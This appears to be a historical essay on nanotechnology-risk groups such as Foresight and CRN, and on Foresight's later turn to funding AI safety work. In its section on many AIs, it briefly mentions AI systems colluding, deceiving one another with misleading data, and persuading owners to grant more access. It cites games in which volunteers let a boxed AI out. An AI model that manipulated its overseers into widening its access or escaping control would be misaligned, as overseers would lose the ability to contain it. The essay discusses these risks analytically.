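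Bosso thought the early interest in nanotechnology's uniqueness had been unproductive. Regulators facing a technology unlike any before it can only wait to see what happens or forbid it until they are certain it is safe, whereas they already know what to ask about a nanotube if it resembles an asbestos fibre. Officials could at least try to apply the main American law on chemicals, which dates from 1976, to a new particle, but a factory that might one day make missiles was much further from anything the law covered.

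Federal spending on nanotechnology's environmental, health and safety risks also rose, from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, when it made up about 5 per cent of all federal nanotechnology research spending. This helps explain why officials did not take up Foresight's and CRN's concerns, but not why the two groups did less work themselves. They had never depended on this funding, and CRN did most of its work while toxicity was coming to dominate the official discussion.

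Gray goo did more direct damage to their reputation. It gave scientists a reason to keep their distance, and even people who liked the technology's promises could dismiss its dangers as science fiction. But AI risk had an embarrassing image too, because films had made killer robots familiar long before the Singularity Institute existed, and work on AI risk grew anyway. A bad image probably does more lasting harm when a field has no working machines to show skeptics.

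### The worry that study speeds the technology

Some people who took the dangers of advanced nanotechnology seriously had a reason not to study them, because the research could speed up the technology. Snodin thought speeding it up would probably be bad, since its effects could be very good or very bad, faster progress might be hard to reverse, and waiting would give people time to learn more. Estimating when the technology might arrive means working out how to build it, and a good account of that would help anyone who wanted to do so. Publicity could also attract scientists and investors, as well as militaries if it discussed weapons.

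Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015) shows that Bostrom also thought faster progress would probably increase existential risk. He worried most about arms races and people who might create gray goo on purpose.

Drexler advised donors that policy research would be premature until more people accepted that the technology was feasible. He therefore proposed meetings to establish its feasibility, choose a path for developing it and attract scientists. If the meetings succeeded, he expected ordinary research funders to pay for the development. Under this plan, a donor who feared the technology would have to encourage people to build it before safety work could have much influence.

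It was also hard to know what safety advice to give. In 2003 CRN wanted a single worldwide development program. By 2014 Phoenix thought it safer for hobbyists and academics to develop the technology gradually in public, which he called a reversal of his earlier position. He worried more about a secret government program, because it would have a military purpose and might give one country a dangerous lead. Since one of the few specialists had changed his mind about something so basic, outsiders had good reason to hesitate before funding either approach.

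This worry cannot explain why the original groups declined. Foresight promoted the technology, and CRN wanted it as soon as it could be made safe. The worry also didn't stop every later donor from showing interest. Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Adam Marblestone, MIT Synthetic Neurobiology Group and MIT Media Lab* (2016) summarizes a talk with Marblestone and Drexler about a self-assembling molecular 3D printer and how to fund such work. The worry better explains why newcomers were cautious. Snodin suggested that funders ask researchers not to share their work widely without approval from people they trusted, and a field that works this way will recruit slowly.

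### The pull of AI

Work on AI risk competed for the same people and offered them more unsolved problems. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in January 2015 that molecular manufacturing had no technical safety research agenda like AI's. He did not think it needed one to prevent accidents, because a nanofactory would make dangerous products only if somebody intended it to. He thought that getting people to build only restricted factories was mainly a problem for institutions. If he was right, a mathematician or programmer who wanted to reduce the danger had little technical work to do.

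Bostrom's interview that May shows that attention had shifted to AI. He discussed several approaches to AI safety in detail and suggested topics for graduate students. He turned to nanotechnology at the end, making three short points, one of which was that it might produce better computers and so speed up AI.

AI also changed the argument for studying nanotechnology. Snodin suspected that plans for nanotechnology would be much less useful if transformative AI came first, since so much else would change. On that view, the more likely it seems that AI will come first, the less useful it is to prepare separately for nanofactories. Snodin, who now uses the name Benedict Bruckamp, published a database of nanotechnology resources in November 2022, and by December 2023 he was writing about projects to reduce the risk from AI.

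His move mattered because few others worked on the subject. Beckstead, who prepared the 2015 study, had worked with Drexler at Oxford and wrote that the study relied substantially on Drexler's perspective. Hilton's profile relied mainly on that study and on Snodin's post. Much of the knowledge in all three came from the same few people, so a donor who read them might have wrongly thought that several organizations had studied the question independently.

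### Which explanations fit the dates

Work on nanotechnology risk was most productive in the few years after 2003, even though the NNI had most of the public money, gray goo had been in the news, and Congress had dropped the feasibility study that Foresight wanted. In those years Foresight revised its Guidelines several times, and CRN published its control plan, recruited its Task Force and wrote its scenarios. The lost funding and bad image came too early to explain the decline after 2008 by themselves, but they help explain why the work took place outside universities and government, often without pay.

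That left the work dependent on a few people, and this explanation fits the timing best. CRN published steadily until about a year before Treder left, and much less of its work is visible afterwards. A field can survive losing one organizer if others want to take over, but few did, probably because there was so little progress to attract them.

Like the nanotechnology groups, the Singularity Institute in 2008 was small, relied heavily on a few people and studied a danger that many scientists considered fanciful. It had one large advantage in Peter Thiel's money. But AI then improved visibly, which brought in researchers and donors who had never heard of the Institute. If somebody had demonstrated a simple assembler in 2012, nanotechnology risk would probably have attracted new people too, despite Smalley's objections.

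AI became a major competitor for funding somewhat later. The rapid progress that persuaded many donors came after 2012, when CRN was already much less active. Competition from AI therefore better explains why nanotechnology risk work did not recover than why it first declined, although a few people, such as Michael Vassar, had moved to AI earlier.

### Whether the move was a mistake

Moving most of the effort elsewhere was the right decision. Nobody had to defend against nanofactories in 2015 or 2022, and more rules written in those years might have become as outdated as Foresight's early rules for free-floating replicators.

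The case for waiting depends on how much warning people would get. Drexler thought informed observers would see certain advances first, such as stiffer molecular structures and machines with more moving parts. Phoenix was less confident, because he thought a secret government program might succeed in as little as ten years and could stay hidden by hiring competent scientists who were not famous enough for anyone to notice that they had stopped publishing. This is possible, but his estimate depends on a secret team being able to quickly solve problems that open research had made little progress on.

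AI could shorten the warning before advanced nanotechnology arrives. Snodin's calculation uses a 16 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040, which gives a 3 per cent chance of nanotechnology by that route. Raising the first figure to 80 per cent, which far more people would accept in 2026 than in 2022, raises the second to 16 per cent. This hardly strengthens the case for large separate nanotechnology organizations, because if AI developed the technology, the main task would be to control the AI. But people working on AI, few of whom are chemists, would need to know which experiments and materials a system would require to build molecular machines.

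Letting the work shrink to about one person was therefore probably a mistake, though a small one. Snodin asked for only two or three people to spend at least half their time on the subject within three years. One project he suggested was identifying the laboratories, bottlenecks and possible breakthroughs that would show progress was speeding up. That would cost very little, and someone who doubts that nanofactories are possible could still do it well.

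## Foresight from 2009 to 2026: the turn to AI

While CRN wound down, Foresight widened its interests. It had renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute in 2005, and it dropped "Nanotech" from the name in June 2009. J. Storrs Hall, its president that year, had already published a book about giving machines a moral sense. In January 2010 Foresight held a conference in Palo Alto on how molecular manufacturing and general AI might advance each other, a connection Drexler had drawn in 1986.

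Tax returns in ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute* show that the organization's revenue in 2010 was $136,880, hardly enough to pay two full-time researchers. Paul Melnyk was president by 2013 and was unpaid that year. Julia Bossmann, who had a degree in psychology and neuroscience and had worked in consulting and start-ups, became president in 2016. In announcing her appointment, the Foresight Institute described its mission as promoting the upsides of nanotechnology, AI and biotechnology and helping to avoid the downsides.

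Most of the growth came under Allison Duettmann, who had studied philosophy and public policy at the London School of Economics, with a focus on AI. According to Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann*, she joined in 2015 and was president and CEO until October 2026. Christine Peterson then returned as interim president, forty years after helping to found the institute. Neither Duettmann's biography nor Foresight Institute's *About*, its staff page, gives a reason for the change. Duettmann moved to the board of directors, which still includes James Bennett, another founder.

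### Where the money came from

Foresight's tax returns show how late the growth came:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.14 million | $0.13 million |
| 2015 | $0.17 million | $0.26 million |
| 2020 | $0.50 million | $0.40 million |
| 2021 | $1.60 million | $1.05 million |
| 2022 | $2.40 million | $1.97 million |
| 2023 | $3.56 million | $2.62 million |
| 2024 | $9.36 million | $3.75 million |

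The jump in 2024 was partly a windfall. In its audited accounts, the Foresight Institute (2026) reported $4.5 million in cryptocurrency gifts, more than half of that year's contributions. Donors restricted nearly all of these gifts to AI safety and an endowment. Foresight's usual policy is to sell such gifts quickly, but cryptocurrency still made up about a third of its recorded assets at year-end.

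Donor-restricted funds grew from $0.4 million to $4.2 million during 2024. By December, they included $2.0 million for whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain into software), $1.4 million for AI safety and $0.4 million for the Feynman Prizes. Foresight spent $1.5 million on its AI safety program that year, about 41 per cent of all spending, and $32,520 on awards. Its total spending on nanotechnology, its original subject, was higher than the awards figure because it also ran nanotechnology workshops, including one with Drexler to launch a platform for molecular engineering. The accounts do not separate the cost of these workshops from that of other events.

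Donors helped choose the new direction. Foresight had been interested in AI from the start, but it had never had much money to give away before, and its donors wanted most of the new money to go to AI.

Not all of Foresight's funders wanted to pay for work on risks. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $290,000 for two Foresight programs. One, Existential Hope, encourages people to imagine good long-term futures and has offered $10,000 for the best new internet meme about such a future.

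### The argument for many AIs

Two books help explain Foresight's AI grants. An earlier version of the Foresight Institute's page on Allison Duettmann lists both among her work. One is *Superintelligence: Coordination & Strategy* (2020), a collection of academic papers she edited with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In one paper, Alexey Turchin, David Denkenberger and Brian Green observe that most safety proposals explain how to control one AI but not how to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. The Foresight Guidelines had the same gap, since they could not bind a developer who ignored them.

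Turchin and his co-authors sort proposals for protecting the whole world into four groups: governments could ban the technology, the first superintelligence could prevent any others, many AIs could police one another, or people could merge with the machines closely enough to share their abilities. Foresight has since mainly funded work on the last two.

In a paper in the same collection, David Manheim gives a reason to be cautious about mutual policing. Systems that work well alone can fail together, because each changes the conditions the others were built for. One system may also learn to feed another misleading data.

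*Gaming the Future* (2022), by Duettmann, Peterson and the computer scientist Mark Miller, describes civilization as already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people and institutions with conflicting aims, none of which controls the rest. The book argues that this system works because so much of it is voluntary. In a trade, for example, both sides expect to gain, and anyone who doesn't can refuse. It argues that AIs could join the system as new participants, so people would not have to agree on one set of values and build it into a single supreme machine.

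Voluntary dealing breaks down if one party can take what it wants, and computer security protects programs from this. On an ordinary computer, a card game can usually read or delete any file that its user can, although it needs to do neither. Under the principle of least authority, each program gets only the access its task requires, so the game could draw in its own window and save its own scores. An AI agent that books flights could spend a fixed sum with an airline but could not open its owner's email. Similarly, the broadcast assembler in Foresight's first guidelines could do nothing unless somebody sent it instructions.

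Miller had been at the Monterey workshop that drafted those guidelines. Foresight's interest in computer security is almost as old. Its Los Altos office was holding weekly meetings on the subject in late 1997, and according to Foresight, the phrase "open source" comes from one of those meetings.

In the recorded Foresight Institute talk *The Long-term Potential of Cryptocommerce*, Duettmann argued that the spread of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI brings both new risks and authoritarian attempts at control. She thinks cryptography offers a way to avoid both, because it lets people who do not trust each other cooperate without a central authority.

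*Gaming the Future* also revives Drexler's active shield, but rival powers, rather than a single leading force, would set up the monitoring together and inspect one another's parts of it. The shield would therefore no longer rely on one side's strength, which Mark Gubrud had attacked in the 1986 plan. However, rivals would have to cooperate before they trust each other, the same problem that stalled CRN's plan for a single international program.

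In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed the opposite, a single AI in charge called the Sysop, because he expected any large number of independent AIs to include an aggressor. A defender of *Gaming the Future* can answer that one aggressor among a hundred will lose if the other 99 protect each other. That is true if nobody has a decisive lead and nobody can use a weapon to win before the others respond, but Drexler and CRN feared nanotechnology because they expected it to make both conditions false.

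Even a stable peace among AIs might exclude people. Traders respect the property of those who have something to offer or can defend themselves, and in a world of superintelligences, ordinary people might eventually have nothing to offer and no way to defend themselves. Least authority is good engineering whether or not the larger vision works, but it cannot stop an AI from persuading its owner to grant it more access. In Yudkowsky's games, the volunteers let the AI out although they were free to refuse.

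### The AI safety grants

Foresight's AI safety grants began with three areas that it thought other funders neglected, and applicants soon wanted more than it could pay. Its plans for 2024, which the Foresight Institute published with a review of the year before, described the grants as oversubscribed and short of funds. According to Foresight Institute's *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants*, it was offering $1.5 million to $2 million a year by November 2024. Two months later, Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) raised that to between $4.5 million and $5.5 million, in four areas:

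- computer security, including least authority, hardened hardware and automated searches for weaknesses
- neurotechnology, including brain–computer interfaces and brain emulation
- safe dealings among many AIs and people, including ways to detect collusion and deception
- automated research and forecasting

The new annual figure was larger than Foresight's total spending in 2024. The $1.4 million it held for AI safety at the end of that year would cover between a quarter and a third of one year's grants at the new rate, so the plan depended on further gifts. In November 2026 the latest accounts on its website were for 2024, too early to show how much it actually awarded under the plan.

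Individual grants have usually run from $10,000 to more than $300,000. The Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) excludes general research on alignment, meaning work to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because many other funders already support it. This is sensible for a small funder, which can add more where nobody else is paying. But the areas Foresight does fund still depend on somebody else solving the alignment problem. If many AIs are to police one another, people need some grounds for trusting the AIs that do the policing. Drexler suggests using systems with different training and no shared history, which is itself a proposal about alignment.

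The neurotechnology grants have the least obvious connection to AI safety. *Increasing the funding distributed by Foresight Institute's AI safety grants*, Foresight's funding application on Manifund, explains the reasoning. An emulated human brain would be an intelligent program that starts out with human values. If such programs existed early enough, they might reduce the danger from an AI without those values. Foresight also hopes that emulations would be easier to interpret and align than other AI. It supports "lo-fi" versions, which would use deep learning on recordings of a person's brain and behaviour instead of copying every cell.

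Human values do not guarantee safety, as the history of dictators shows, and an emulation that ran a thousand times faster than its original might be hard to control. Another difficulty, which Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence* (2014), is that scientists partway to copying a brain may learn enough to build a brain-inspired AI that is not a copy of anybody, and so hasten the kind of AI they were trying to forestall.

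Timing is the more immediate problem. Foresight judges proposals partly on whether they can produce results within one to three years, because it expects human-level AI soon. In late 2025, Foresight's *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* announced one result of its funding, a report on the state of brain emulation by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons, Philip Shiu and two others. Shiu had earlier led a simulation based on the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram does not record everything that affects how the cells behave. A full human emulation within three years is therefore very unlikely unless AI does much of the work, in which case the emulation would arrive after the AI it was meant to compete with.

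The report is useful because it lets other people check how realistic the idea is. The rest of the program is harder to judge because Foresight's list of past grantees gives no sums or results. The list includes Miller, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Adam Gleave of FAR AI, the neuroscientist Ed Boyden, and Gernot Heiser, a leader of the work on seL4, a small operating system core whose code researchers have proved to match its specification. Grantees have to send Foresight progress reports twice a year. Publishing a short summary of each report would take little work and would let donors see which of these unusual projects had succeeded.

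### Offices in San Francisco and Berlin

In November 2025 Foresight changed how it makes grants. It announced two "AI Nodes", in San Francisco and Berlin, which would combine funding, office space and computers controlled by the institute. It now gives priority to applicants who want to work at a Node in person and to projects in which AI does most of the work. A partner organization has since opened a third Node in Cape Town.

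Foresight's reason for owning computers goes back to *Gaming the Future*. Foresight fears that AI may give people the means to destroy civilization, and that a few companies will control the computing power, the talent and the decisions. A researcher who rents everything from those companies can work only as long as they allow it. A cluster in a shared office cannot train anything close to the most advanced models, so the Nodes will do little to change who leads in AI. But they could let small groups run open models on private data, or test security tools, without asking permission.

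Foresight Institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* listed seven subjects for the first grants: security, privacy, cooperation among AIs, tools for science and forecasting, neurotechnology, longevity and molecular nanotechnology. The next call, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, grouped the work under local computing, coordination and accountability, and "AI-first science". Its typical grants were smaller, at $30,000 to $100,000.

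Several of Foresight's old ideas have survived in these programs. Foresight ran a betting market on AI in 2000, and 25 years later its grantees included a forecaster at the prediction website Metaculus. Bill Joy told Foresight's drafters in 2000 that developers should have to carry insurance. Foresight's 2026 call for proposals includes AI insurance, which would require insurers to estimate how dangerous a system is before setting a price. Foresight still awards the Feynman Prizes each year and has added the Norm Hardy Prize for computer security that ordinary people can use.

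Foresight has largely stopped trying to write rules for a whole technology. It now mostly finds and funds researchers, which suits AI, where large companies and governments already write the policies. The change is more surprising in nanotechnology, where nobody has taken over writing the rules. In their first funding call, the Nodes offered money for designing, simulating and assembling nanomachines, but did not ask for work on keeping them safe.

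### Faster science and safety together

In its call for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, the Foresight Institute says it wants science and safety to "accelerate in tandem" with AI. Critics had complained since the 1980s that Foresight promoted the technology it warned about, and the complaint applies here too. An AI that proposes hypotheses and designs experiments can help people develop a vaccine, a weapon or a more capable AI. Foresight counts such tools as safety work because people will need to understand events faster, but people can also use them for other purposes.

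Speeding up protective and dangerous technologies together has a less obvious effect than Bostrom's differential development. Suppose a dangerous technology is ten years away and the defence against it is twelve years away, leaving the world exposed for two years. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the danger arrives after five years and the defence after six, so the exposed period shrinks to one year, which is an argument for Foresight's approach. But suppose the world also needs a treaty, and governments take seven years to negotiate one at any speed of research. The treaty would be ready three years before the danger at the slower pace, but two years after it at the faster pace.

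The approach therefore looks best for threats that a technical defence can stop, such as attacks on software, where a tool that finds weaknesses also lets the owner fix them before an attacker can use them. It looks worse for molecular manufacturing, because Drexler and Phoenix both thought that stopping a factory from making weapons was mainly a problem for institutions.

Foresight's defenders can fairly reply that a few million dollars barely affects the speed of AI, because companies spend vastly more on it. The same sum may matter a good deal in a neglected branch of security. The reply is weaker for nanotechnology, because so few people are working toward the nanofactory that a small program could noticeably influence its direction.

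Foresight's requirement that Node grantees release their code, data and other outputs openly needs more thought. Open release fits Foresight's belief in decentralized technology and makes results easy to check. But the call includes some advanced biology and automated nanotechnology, and Snodin had advised against sharing nanotechnology research so freely. Although most of what a $100,000 project can produce is harmless, a funder that takes Drexler's warnings seriously should be able to make exceptions, and the published conditions do not provide for any.

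### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

Nobody has built a nanofactory or anything close to one. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, a sympathetic survey of Drexler's ideas, Ventura (2026) still calls it a long-term goal. But researchers have made real progress in three kinds of precise construction, each with different limits.

The most flexible material so far is DNA. In DNA origami, about two hundred short strands fold one long strand into a chosen shape, typically around 100 nanometres across, and a single test tube produces billions of copies. In 2023 researchers at New York University, working in the tradition of the Feynman Prize winner Nadrian Seeman, described a DNA machine of about this size that can copy itself. It grips parts, aligns them so that ultraviolet light can join them, and releases the product.

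This is a replicator, but it depends on the researchers, who supply parts that are already complex and drive each step by changing the temperature and switching on the light. If the machine escaped, it would have no parts and no instructions. Foresight's drafters asked for much the same restrictions in 2000, but here they result from the limits of the chemistry, so nobody has to impose them. The products are also made of DNA, which is soft and comes apart when heated, so the machine is no closer than a ribosome to building with diamond.

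Proteins are more capable and harder to design. David Baker, who won a Feynman Prize in 2004, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new ones, and AI programs can now propose proteins with a chosen shape. In 2022 his laboratory reported proteins that fit together as an axle and a ring. The parts shifted between positions, but nothing drove them in one direction. Living cells contain proteins that are driven in one direction, so such motors are possible. A programmable factory would need a great many of these parts working together without errors.

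Scanning probe microscopes come closest to what Drexler described in *Nanosystems*, because a tip acts on one chosen spot. In 2012, physicists in Australia made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom by removing chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. Zyvex began selling a machine for this kind of patterning in 2022. Customers can use the machine to make quantum devices, but not to build another one like it.

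The method is far too slow for making ordinary products. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a factory that makes a kilogram in an hour has to place about 10²² atoms every second. A tip that placed one atom a second would be about 10²² times too slow. By Phoenix's scaling argument, only far smaller and faster tools that build one another could close that gap.

Phoenix's three milestones from 2005 are a fair measure of what remains. Researchers have reached the first, placing molecules precisely under programmed control, in several materials. The DNA machine is a limited example of the second, using such systems to build more of them, because somebody else has to make its parts. Nobody has a working example of the third, combining the output of countless small machines into one large product. Nor has anybody shown how to get from machines made of DNA or protein to machines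 that build with harder materials, which Smalley doubted could be done. There is no sound way to estimate from this how many years the remaining work will take.

### Whether AI could shorten the wait

Forecasts based on the last forty years of progress will be wrong if AI changes the pace of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. They list nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that might follow, along with bioweapons and drone swarms. Nanotechnology is the most speculative of the three, because drones already exist and engineered pathogens need much less new science.

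Faster research could still bring the technology uncomfortably soon. Snodin estimated that, if the technology is possible, it has an even chance of arriving by about 2110, which was 88 years away when he made the estimate. If research went ten times as fast, 88 years of work would take less than nine.

That calculation assumes that every part of the research speeds up equally. AI can already propose a protein much faster than a person can, but somebody still has to make it and test it, and AI does not make the reactions run faster. Ventura describes laboratories where software and robots plan and carry out experiments on new materials, which would remove some of this delay. Research on machines that build with diamond would probably speed up less at first, because there are so few experiments to learn from. Good simulations might replace some of the missing experiments, but it is very hard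 to know how many.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people cannot leave all such problems to a future superintelligence, even one that does what they want, because some decisions will come and some opportunities to act will pass before it is available. They worry about the people in charge of an AI as well as the AI itself. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly would design weapons on request, so solving alignment would not remove the danger that Drexler ranked first in 1986.

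This strengthens the case for Snodin's proposal for a small effort to monitor laboratory progress, but it is not yet a reason to revive CRN's thirty studies. The same AI would also speed up work on germs and drones, which would probably become dangerous sooner. A protein machine that builds its own parts from simple chemicals would be one sign that advanced nanotechnology was near.
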